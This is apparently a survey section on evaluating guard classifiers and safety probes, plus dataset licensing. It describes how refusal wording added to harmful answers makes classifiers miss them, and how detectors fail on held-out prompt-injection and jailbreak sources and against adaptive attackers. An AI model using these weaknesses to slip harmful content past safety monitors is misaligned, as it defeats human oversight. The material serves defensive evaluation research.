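*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes these high rates partly to a lack of harmful training examples in the two groups, but its data doesn't support this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic records and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones, compared with 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. Translation quality or the base model's knowledge of each language may matter more, though the paper doesn't test either.

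Refusals can become a similar clue when a classifier learns to judge responses. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are refusals, all labeled harmless. The paper found nearly the same pattern in GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner family of guard classifiers, where only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

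Most of these labels are probably correct. But a response can contain refusal wording and still give harmful help, and the data include almost no examples of this. A classifier that labels every response with refusal wording as harmless therefore makes almost no errors in training.

Feng and colleagues tested whether guard classifiers had learned this shortcut by adding refusal wording to otherwise unchanged harmful answers. They counted how often a classifier flagged the original answer but missed at least one altered version. This happened with 16% to 38% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest for three classifiers trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train, and with 5% to 6% for two trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Adding sentences without a refusal caused misses of 1% to 6% across all five classifiers, so refusal wording in particular had little effect on the two Aegis-trained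 classifiers.

Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, which range from direct refusals to explanations of the danger and offers of other help. Training on this variety may make a classifier rely less on refusal wording to recognize a harmless answer. However, the set has no harmful answers that contain refusal wording. Adding some, labeled as harmful, would be a more direct remedy.

The comparison can't establish that Aegis 2.0 prevents the problem, because the two groups also differ in their base models and training methods, and smaller models within a family were generally more vulnerable. Some Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classifiers, whose training data is undisclosed, showed the same weakness to varying degrees. Feng and colleagues switched off a small share of the internal components in seven existing classifiers, rather than retraining one on corrected data. This reduced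 the average rate of these misses on WildGuardTest from 16.4% to 3.4%. Performance on unaltered answers changed little on average, so the classifiers could still recognise much of the harmful content without the shortcut.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) reports an experiment that better isolates the effect of the training data on CompanionGuard, a guard classifier for AI companions (chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners). A long conversation may be harmless until one late message breaks the policy. If the whole conversation is labeled unsafe, a classifier can learn to associate the earlier, harmless messages with harm.

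The experiment compares a classifier trained on full conversations with one whose unsafe labels apply at the first offending turn. Both use the same base model, settings and random seed, and each was trained on 6,813 safe and 10,033 unsafe examples. Placing the labels more precisely reduced the false positive rate from 45.9% to 27.05%. Accuracy rose by 3.26 points, while F1 for the unsafe class stayed about the same.

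Such a large fall in false positives would normally raise accuracy by more than that. If the test set has roughly the same mix of safe and unsafe examples as the training data, the figures imply that recall fell by about seven points. The more precise labels therefore probably made the classifier less likely to flag both harmful and harmless conversations, though the drop was much larger for harmless ones. The experiment used only one random seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain if the training were repeated.

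## What happens when a whole source is held out

A company that installs a guard classifier will run it on its own users' prompts, which come from a source outside the training data. Most published scores come from randomly splitting prompts pooled from several sources into training and test sets, so every source in the test set is also in the training set. A stricter test leaves one whole source out of training and scores the classifier on that source.

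### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Suppose that a training mixture has two single-class datasets. Source A contains 1,000 harmful prompts, all worded as commands, and source B contains 1,000 harmless prompts, all worded as questions. A classifier that flags every command and passes every question has learned nothing about harm, but it scores 100% on a random split. Now suppose that a new source has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and that 30% of each are commands:

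| | Flagged (commands) | Passed (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (500) | 150 | 350 |
| Harmless prompts (500) | 150 | 350 |

Recall and the false positive rate are both 30%, accuracy is 50% and the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The wording is a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data was collected. The refusal phrases in WildGuardMix are another.

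Real classifiers can do even worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. A Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on the harmful set ForbiddenQuestions and harmless instructions from Alpaca was 99.4% accurate on other prompts from those sources, but it caught only 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench and 0.5% of those in HarmBench. One likely reason is that AdvBench's commands look more like Alpaca's instructions than like the questions in ForbiddenQuestions. Across seven models and two training sets, recall on HarmBench never exceeded 30.5%.

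To test whether wording was responsible, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts and Alpaca flagged 64% to 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. On a random split, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, usually with an accuracy above 95%.

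Random splits can also put close variants of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) scored 100% on a random split in which 70.1% of the test rows shared their first 50 characters with a training row. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of three attack types withheld from training.

### The leave-one-dataset-out test

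The leave-one-dataset-out test applies the stricter rule to every source in turn. For a mixture of *K* datasets:

1. Remove one dataset, *D*ᵢ, completely.
2. Train a new classifier on the other *K* − 1 datasets.
3. Run that classifier on *D*ᵢ and record its score.
4. Put *D*ᵢ back and repeat with the next dataset, until each has been left out once.

The result for each dataset is:

LODOᵢ = *M*(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

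Here *f*₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without *D*ᵢ, and *M* is a measure such as accuracy.

Single-class datasets complicate the choice of *M*. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the same as recall, and AUC is undefined because it requires both harmful and harmless prompts. One solution is to pool the predictions for all the held-out datasets and calculate a single AUC. But those predictions come from *K* different classifiers, which may not score prompts on the same scale, so the pooled AUC can fall even if each classifier ranks the prompts in its own test well.

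Closely related datasets must also be held out together, or the classifier will still train on near-copies of the test data. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, merged two collections of password-extraction attacks because both used the same system prompt. This reduced the number of datasets in the test from 18 to 17.

### Fomin's results

The mixture has about 105,000 samples, of which 47% are malicious. For each of four language models, Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which repeats a random split five times, with the leave-one-dataset-out test:

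| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random malicious sample scores below a random harmless one rises from 0.4% to 8.8% when a whole source is held out. For the smallest model, the published AUCs imply a gap of 16.9 points rather than 16.5, but the difference is too small to matter.

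The averages hide large differences between sources. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset left out | Contents | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 42.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly harmful adversarial prompts | 78.6% |
| Yanismiraoui | Adversarial prompts in several languages | 55.8% |
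| InjecAgent | Injections hidden in tool outputs | 98.9% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 82.6% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |

The standard deviation across all 17 datasets is about 16 points, so Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is little help in predicting performance on a new source. The interval is narrow because the number of samples is large, but performance on a new source is uncertain because there are only 17 datasets to learn from.

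AdvBench and HarmBench are similar enough that training on one helps a probe classify the other. When Fomin held out both, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The low figure for HarmBench also depends on the probe's design. A probe that read the last token of the formatted prompt, instead of the last token of the user's message, caught 65.0% of HarmBench but was less accurate over the whole mixture.

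HarmBench prompts can be detected. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts while flagging 3.0% of harmless samples. With its threshold set to the same false positive rate, the probe caught 63.9%. But Llama Guard 3 may have been trained on very similar requests, while each probe was tested on a dataset left out of its training.

Only 920 of the 105,000 samples come from AdvBench and HarmBench. Much of the rest of the malicious half consists of prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The overall gap is therefore mainly evidence about detectors of attacks on AI systems. The results for individual datasets are more relevant to classifiers of harmful requests than the pooled AUC is.

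### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

Fomin's explanation starts with how easy it is to tell the sources apart. A second classifier, trained to identify which dataset a sample came from, was 89.1% accurate on the raw activations that the main probe used and 96.6% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of mostly zero values, which are often easier to interpret. Many of the datasets in the mixture contain only one class, so identifying one of them as the source also reveals the label.

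Other work has found similar effects. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the scores of two safety probes separated one harmless collection from another with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.87, where a probe that detects only harm should score about 0.5. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that on many public safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, and that a probe can nearly reach its maximum score after 32 training examples. The paper constructs pairs of examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label.

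But a classifier may be able to identify sources without relying on that ability. Fomin's several checks don't support the idea that single-class datasets cause the whole problem.

On five datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when the classifier had not trained on the dataset. This drop can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point difference in AUC. Fomin excluded a sixth dataset, BIPIA, because it is 95% malicious, but kept WildJailbreak, which is 91% malicious. Recognising the source can't by itself produce a high score on a balanced dataset, so something else must contribute to the drop. However, the single-class datasets were still in the training data, and a classifier could have learned shortcuts from them that lowered its accuracy on the mixed ones.

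A cleaner check would train only on sources that contain both harmful and harmless examples. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, came close to this by training on one of four such datasets at a time and testing on the other three. Across the 12 combinations, a detector that compares each input with typical harmful and harmless examples was on average 1.59 points more accurate than an ordinary classifier. But this design can't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the labels also differ between datasets. WildGuardMix's labels apply to prompts, while those in BeaverTails apply to a question and its answer together, and another of the four datasets contains attacks hidden in word-substitution ciphers. Some answers counted as errors in such a test are therefore probably correct by the labeling standard of the training dataset.

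Fomin also tried to find individual shortcuts. Each feature *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ in the probe trained on everything and a weight *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in the probe trained without dataset *i*. Its retention is the lowest ratio across all the datasets:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if it loses more than half its weight when one dataset is held out. On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% under the other cutoffs Fomin tried. The measure can also mislabel useful features as shortcuts. Only one source in the merged mixture consists of password-extraction attacks, so a feature that genuinely detects them could lose most of its weight when that source is held out.

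Removing the 14 features barely changed the average AUC on the mixed-class datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Four changed how much each dataset, attack category or class counted in training, and altered accuracy by −1.0 to 0.0 points. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for using information that identifies the dataset, added 0.4 points but gave unstable results. Zeroing the shortcut features on Gemma added 0.7 points.

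For the seventh remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall, compared with 0.02 points when Fomin removed 16 random directions. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Information about the source therefore seems to overlap with information about harm, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

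Two other causes could produce the same gap. Leaving out a dataset may remove a whole type of attack from training, so the classifier fails on attacks unlike any it has seen. The held-out dataset may also follow a different labelling policy, in which case even a classifier that had learned the training data's policy perfectly would score lower. The leave-one-dataset-out test measures the combined effect of unfamiliar wording, unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar policies.

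*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) separates these causes better by keeping the topic fixed. Schwarz trained probes on five models with 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, much like the two sources in the worked example. The test used 70 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. The probes' AUC was at least 0.996 on other AdvBench prompts versus harmless XSTest prompts, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. Thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

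These probes had learned more than where a prompt came from. They scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, and they rarely blocked XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts. However, no single threshold separated the two kinds of request across topics. Training directly on matched pairs restored the distinction on the three models Schwarz tried, which suggests that the activations contained the necessary information but the probe had not learned to use it from the original training data.

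### Later tests and a contrary result

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test with 13 datasets on Llama-3.1-8B and two models not used in the first study, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They calculated an AUC for each all-malicious dataset by comparing its prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones. AdvBench was again easy, with AUCs of 98.0% to 98.7%, and HarmBench was again harder, at 80.9% to 89.1%. This shows that HarmBench's low recall in the first study was not due only to where Fomin set the threshold. Both studies come from Zenity and share many datasets and one model, so the second is not fully independent.

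In the new study, David and Fomin added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. On Llama, the HarmBench score rose from 80.9% to 91.1%, though they don't claim to have closed the gap. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the average almost as much, so asking for a classification seems to matter more than how the classes are defined.

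Models often classify prompts accurately when researchers ask them directly instead of training a probe. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models in their study whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, and accuracy on each dataset was between 96.5% and 100%. These datasets are well known and their cases are obvious, so the result may not extend to borderline prompts. It suggests that the probes failed on HarmBench because their training was narrow, not because the models couldn't recognise such requests.

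One prompt-injection detector seems to transfer almost perfectly. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained it on Enron emails and tested it on other collections, including Wikipedia and web text, where its AUC was at least 0.9996. The team had inserted the same type of attack into half of the documents in each collection, so the source did not predict the label and the task stayed the same. They also cut every document to 100 words, and the paper notes that thresholds have to account for document length. The result is compatible with Fomin's because the test lacked most of the differences that make a new source difficult.

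### Ready-made classifiers on unfamiliar material

Few companies can retrain a commercial guard classifier without one of its sources, but anyone can test it on new material. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 classifiers on a benchmark covering eight domains. (The benchmark is a different project from the PolyGuard-Qwen classifier.) The team collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 rules from them and had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke each rule. A further step turned these into safe examples on the same topics. The table gives F1 scores for six of the classifiers:

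| Classifier | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

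No classifier is best everywhere, and a newer version can be worse than an older one. On code generation, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 13.8, compared with 51.0 for Llama Guard 2. The best of the 19 classifiers scores 64.0 there, which is lower than the 66.7 a program would get by flagging everything if half of the examples are unsafe.

Kang and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about unseen sources than the leave-one-dataset-out test. They did not control what the classifiers had trained on, so some may have seen similar examples. A score near zero may also mean that a product's policy never covered insider trading or insecure code, so the product wasn't built to detect them. Language models wrote the examples, and the style of those examples could have raised or lowered a classifier's score.

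Microsoft researchers found similar variation with public datasets. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three open classifiers on 13 datasets and weighted each dataset equally. Average accuracy was 58% for Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B), 68% for Qwen3Guard (8B) and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard (20B). The classifiers flagged 6% to 10% of harmless inputs but missed 46% to 59% of those they should have flagged. Several of the datasets contain prompt injections, which probably lowered the scores of classifiers designed for harmful content.

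The team then ran the leave-one-dataset-out test on models that predict whether the classifier's decision is correct. GPT-5.4, given ten examples from the other datasets, judged Granite Guardian's decisions correctly 84% of the time. On 11 of the 13 held-out datasets, it did better than simply trusting the classifier. For Qwen3Guard, the same method helped on only six of the 13. Models that check a classifier's decisions therefore also have trouble with unfamiliar sources.

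### Live traffic and adaptive attackers

Holding out a public dataset only approximates live use. Fomin notes that the test will understate the problem if the datasets share methods, and could err in either direction if they don't resemble a product's real traffic. Shared prompts can also make the test too easy. Fomin's audit found a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates between datasets, so copies of some test prompts stayed in the training data. All of the duplicates were harmless prompts.

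A detector's threshold is a particular weakness, because an operator has to choose it before knowing what users will send. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detectors of adversarial prompts to flag 5% of the harmless instructions in Dolly. One detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the language model it monitored. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8%.

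Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to the target, but it also showed that the detectors missed most attacks of some types, including some types with a high AUC. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each type of attack, at a low false positive rate measured on realistic traffic. An operator can measure that rate on the same labelled sample of real traffic needed to set the threshold.

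Testing on a held-out dataset doesn't show how a classifier will handle attackers who change a prompt until it gets through, because the dataset's prompts are fixed and nobody wrote them in response to that classifier. Fomin cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences, and advises developers to test against such attacks separately, even when a classifier does well on every held-out source.

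## Licences and the terms a mixture inherits

A licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work under stated conditions. The makers of a dataset built from several sources can license what they added, such as new prompts and labels, but they can't grant rights they don't hold in the prompts they borrowed. Those prompts are still subject to the licences and conditions of their source datasets.

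### What the common licences allow

Röttger and colleagues recorded the licence of each of the 144 datasets in their review:

| Licence | Datasets | Share | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 58 | 40.3% | Anyone may use, change, share or sell the work if copies keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | 23 | 16.0% | Similar, with added patent protections |
| CC BY 4.0 and variants | 43 | 29.9% | Users must credit the source and say what they changed; some variants add limits |
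| Custom | 2 | 1.4% | Whatever the owner wrote |
| None stated | 15 | 10.4% | No permission given |

The review also reports that 15 datasets (10.4%) have a CC BY-NC licence, which bars commercial use. These must be among the 43 in the CC BY row, because the rows already add up to 141 and another 15 would exceed the total of 144. That leaves 28 CC BY datasets without the ban, so about three quarters of the 144 allow commercial use according to their own labels. The three datasets missing from the rows presumably have licences that the review doesn't list.

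The abbreviations in a Creative Commons licence's name indicate its restrictions. NC bars commercial use. SA, or share-alike, requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. ND bars publishing adapted versions.

Some chat datasets use the Open Data Commons Attribution licence (ODC-By), which lets people copy and share a database if they credit its source. It covers the database as a collection, but not necessarily the individual items in it. If a chatbot user pasted a song lyric into a prompt, the dataset's ODC-By licence would not cover the lyric.

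When a dataset has no licence, the rights holder keeps full copyright by default (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label*, 2026). The paper cites earlier work that found no recognisable licence tag on 74.7% of Hugging Face datasets, so the published safety datasets are much better documented than the average upload. Researchers sometimes use unlicensed data anyway. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses three datasets with no explicit licence and limits itself to non-commercial work. It relies on what the datasets' papers say about academic research, which would give a company little to rely on.

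The law may permit some uses of a dataset that has no licence, and a stated licence can cover less than it seems to. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a licence rests on the assumption that its author has a copyright interest in the dataset. Whether the author has one depends on where the data came from and what the author added.

### The terms behind WildGuardMix

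WildGuardMix is mostly synthetic, but it also contains prompts from several public collections. These are the terms on its main ingredients:

| Material | Terms | May others redistribute it? | May they use it commercially? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Custom agreement | No | Yes |
| WildChat | ODC-By | Yes, with credit | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | MIT | Yes, with notices | Yes |
| GPT-4 outputs | OpenAI's terms of use | Generally yes | Yes, with limits on training competing models |

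LMSYS-Chat-1M is unusual because its licence agreement restricts sharing more than commercial use. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark of language models' values, the agreement allows research and commercial development but bars distribution, disclosure or transfer to third parties. Users must also apply suitable safety measures and may not try to identify the people in the conversations. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) uses both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and redistributes no raw conversations from either.

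WildChat's terms have changed. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released the dataset under Ai2's ImpACT licences, but papers from 2026 give its licence as ODC-By. People who downloaded it early may therefore have accepted different terms from those who download it now. A builder can avoid confusion by saving a dated copy of the licence with the data.

The same prompt can also reach a mixture under different licences. *ExpGuard* takes some prompts directly from HH-RLHF under the MIT licence and others from Aegis 2.0 under CC BY 4.0, but Aegis 2.0 also contains HH-RLHF prompts. Both licences allow commercial use, so the difference matters little here. If Aegis 2.0 had barred commercial use, a company would have had good reason to take those prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

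The LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts are the hardest to reconcile with WildGuardMix's release. Ai2 offers WildGuardMix for download with some of these prompts included, although the LMSYS-Chat-1M agreement bars transfer to third parties. This does not prove a breach, because the owner could have given separate permission. A cautious user could remove all the in-the-wild prompts, if they can be identified from the records, but WildGuard did worse on ToxicChat when trained without them.

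Real conversations also supplied the tactics behind the adversarial prompts. Copyright generally protects wording rather than ideas, so borrowing a tactic raises fewer copyright problems than copying a prompt. But a contract can restrict more than copyright does, so whether a tactic can be reused also depends on the contract's exact wording.

### When another dataset builds on the mixture

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built MSafeTemp, a multilingual safety dataset, from prompts in two existing datasets. They took 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, replaced the harmful phrases with placeholders, translated the resulting templates and filled them with new phrases. This produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They did the same with 200 HarmBench prompts to make a test set of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

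The MSafeTemp documentation states that the terms of WildGuardMix and HarmBench govern redistribution of the derived prompts, regardless of the Apache 2.0 licence on the models that generated them. Elsewhere, the paper describes the full release as "under a permissive license" and gives the models' permissive terms as a reason. Both statements can be true only if the upstream terms allow a permissive release. Anyone who reuses MSafeTemp therefore has to check the terms of WildGuardMix and its sources.

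Neuwinger and colleagues add that their cultural details come from model-written descriptions, not scraped text, and so carry no third-party restrictions. That argument applies to the words that fill the placeholders, but not to the borrowed sentences around them. WildGuardMix labels 2,490 of the 2,500 seed prompts as adversarial, and most of its harmful adversarial prompts are synthetic. The limits on using language models' outputs are therefore probably more relevant to MSafeTemp than the ban on sharing LMSYS-Chat-1M.

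### Combining three datasets

Suppose a team wants to merge three datasets. Set A has 1,000 prompts under the MIT licence. Set B has 600 under CC BY-NC 4.0, the licence on BeaverTails. Set C has 400 under an agreement that, like LMSYS-Chat-1M's, allows commercial use but not redistribution.

| Planned use | Set A | Set B | Set C | Prompts available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier for non-commercial research | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,000 |
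| Train a classifier to sell | Yes | No | Yes | 1,400 |
| Publish the prompts | Yes | Yes | No | 1,600 |
| Publish the prompts for commercial use | Yes | No | No | 1,000 |

The table assumes that the team follows each dataset's terms as written and relies on no legal exception. A mixture can then be used for a given purpose only if every source allows it. Mahari and colleagues apply a similar rule when a single dataset has several licences, taking the strictest terms on commercial use, credit and share-alike.

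The team therefore can't publish one file with all 2,000 prompts under these terms, and an MIT label on the file wouldn't change that. The team could publish A and B as two files, each with its own licence. A company could then use A without working out which prompts in a merged file it couldn't use.

For C, the team could publish item identifiers, its own labels and a script that picks out the 400 prompts. Each user would accept the owner's agreement, download the original and run the script. The script will fail if the owner deletes or renumbers items, so the list should name the exact version and include a checksum (a short code computed from the text) for each prompt. The team should also check that the agreement doesn't restrict publishing labels based on the data. It could instead ask the owner for written permission to redistribute the 400 prompts.

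*ExpGuard* combines the first two approaches. It releases its Aegis 2.0, HH-RLHF and WildChat prompts under their original licences, withholds the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts and explains how to get that dataset from its provider. This respects each source's terms but makes the work harder to reproduce, because the published files lack 5,345 of the 9,025 prompts sampled from real conversations.

Separate files are also useful when two licences conflict. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict as one licence requiring something that another prohibits. Suppose the team adds a set under CC BY-SA. If the merged file counts as an adaptation, the share-alike term requires a licence that allows commercial use, but set B's licence prohibits commercial use, so no single licence for the merged file would satisfy both.

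*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of the citations in chatbots' answers, avoids this problem by applying separate terms to each part of its release. Its questions come from Stack Exchange and keep that site's CC BY-SA licence. The researchers' results are under CC BY, and their code is under MIT. For the web pages they crawled, they publish only the addresses and the cited sentences, because checking the terms of 231,105 pages was impractical.

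### Users' prompts and models' outputs

A chat dataset contains text from two parties outside the research team, the user and the model provider. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that visitors to the website where its data was collected had to accept terms that let the operators release their conversations. WildChat's users also agreed to data sharing before they could chat. Such an agreement gives the operator permission to publish the prompts but not ownership of them. It also can't cover text that the user had no right to share, such as a colleague's email. Whether users understood what they agreed to is a separate, ethical question.

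Many prompts may be too short or ordinary for copyright protection. In that case, neither the user nor the dataset's maker can use copyright to stop others from copying them. A contract such as the LMSYS-Chat-1M agreement could still bind anyone who accepted it.

Model providers generally allow customers to publish what their models write. *Verified Misguidance* reports checking the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity on 24 April 2026. All five gave ownership of responses to the customer, and none prohibited academic redistribution. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' advice, describes a similar review before the release of model responses under CC BY 4.0.

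A customer may own a model's output and have permission to publish it, but still have agreed to limits on training with it. OpenAI's terms, for instance, restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models. Such limits led Ghosh and colleagues to rule out WildGuardMix for commercial training. By contrast, Mahari and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a coding model whose licence allowed commercial use although its training data included restricted OpenAI outputs.

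It is less clear whether the restriction binds someone who only downloads a dataset and never accepted OpenAI's terms. Mahari and colleagues flag collections that contain OpenAI outputs, but say only that their presence may or may not affect commercial use. *Verified Misguidance* is stricter and tells anyone who reuses its data to follow each provider's terms in force at the time of reuse. A condition that a provider adds after publication could then affect the dataset.

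It is also debatable whether a guard classifier competes with a chatbot. A classifier that only returns labels can't replace ChatGPT, but OpenAI also offers moderation tools. Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, wrote many of the responses in WildGuardMix, which is a further complication. A builder who wants commercial users can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a model with suitable output terms before generating any data.

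### Does a data licence bind the classifier?

Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* lists the classifier's licence as Apache 2.0, although its training data came from sources with several different terms. Copyright law partly determines whether those terms also bind the classifier. They could apply if the trained weights count as a copy or adaptation of the prompts, but the developer may not need the data licence at all if the law allows training without permission.

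In the United States, whether copyrighted material can be used for training without permission often depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, contrast the outcomes of two 2025 cases, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. They report that litigation and the US Copyright Office's analysis focus on whether the new work competes with the original and whether training keeps copies of protected material.

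How a developer obtained the data can also matter. *Don't Trust the Label* describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

These cases were about books and legal material, so they are only a rough guide to harmful-prompt datasets. A guard classifier outputs labels, so it seems unlikely to replace a collection of prompts. But a dataset owner who also sells a classifier could argue that another classifier trained on the dataset competes with their own.

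A contract can explicitly cover the classifier as well as the data. Idiap's *Research Use of Data Agreement v1.0* bars using "the Data or any Results in any commercial offering". A trained classifier could well count as a result, so a company that accepted this agreement might be unable to sell a classifier trained on the data. The agreement also states that it doesn't restrict uses that a legal exception already permits, so the company could argue that fair use covers its training.

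A classifier's licence may not cover the prompts used to train it. One model licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, explicitly excludes the training data. A company using a model under that licence would need separate permission to copy the data and train a successor.

### Restrictions on what people may do

Some owners restrict particular uses, whether commercial or not. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) cover its datasets and models and disallow uses such as harassment, fraud and writing malicious code. They exempt work solely for scientific research and development. Without this exemption, a researcher testing whether a model would write malware could appear to break the rules.

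Ai2's guidelines are less clear for commercial users. They describe Ai2's tools as intended for research and education, and they disallow using outputs in larger decision-making systems that influence actions or policies without human involvement. A filter that blocks prompts automatically could fit that description, but the WildGuard model card lists content moderation as an intended use, so Ai2 probably doesn't mean to prohibit ordinary filtering.

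Ai2 can end a user's access over harms that are not on the list, but changes to the guidelines do not apply to tools a user has already accessed. Two companies could therefore hold identical files under different rules if one accessed them before a change and the other after. The WildGuard classifier is licensed under Apache 2.0, but users must also accept the guidelines to download it. If someone passed on a copy with only the Apache licence attached, the next user might never learn about the guidelines.

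### How licences get lost

The closest evidence on re-uploads comes from Mahari and colleagues, who traced more than 1,800 text datasets in 44 collections used to train language models. They compared licence labels on Hugging Face with the licences the original authors had chosen. In 66% of the cases they analysed, the label was in a different category of permitted use, often a more permissive one. More than 70% of the datasets had no specified licence on the sites that hosted them, but searching papers and repositories reduced this to about 30%, so a missing label often means that the licence is recorded elsewhere. The audit dates from 2023 and covers few harmful-prompt datasets, so its rates may not apply to them.

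A dataset can have a correct licence label but lack the licence text or copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* audited 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that only 3.5% included the full licence text and only 2.3% included both the text and a copyright notice. The paper argues that reuse may fall outside the licence when these are missing, because users can't pass on notices they never received. A court might well treat the label as evidence that the owner meant to give permission, so the omission creates uncertainty more than it proves infringement, and the owner can fix it by adding one file with the text and notice.

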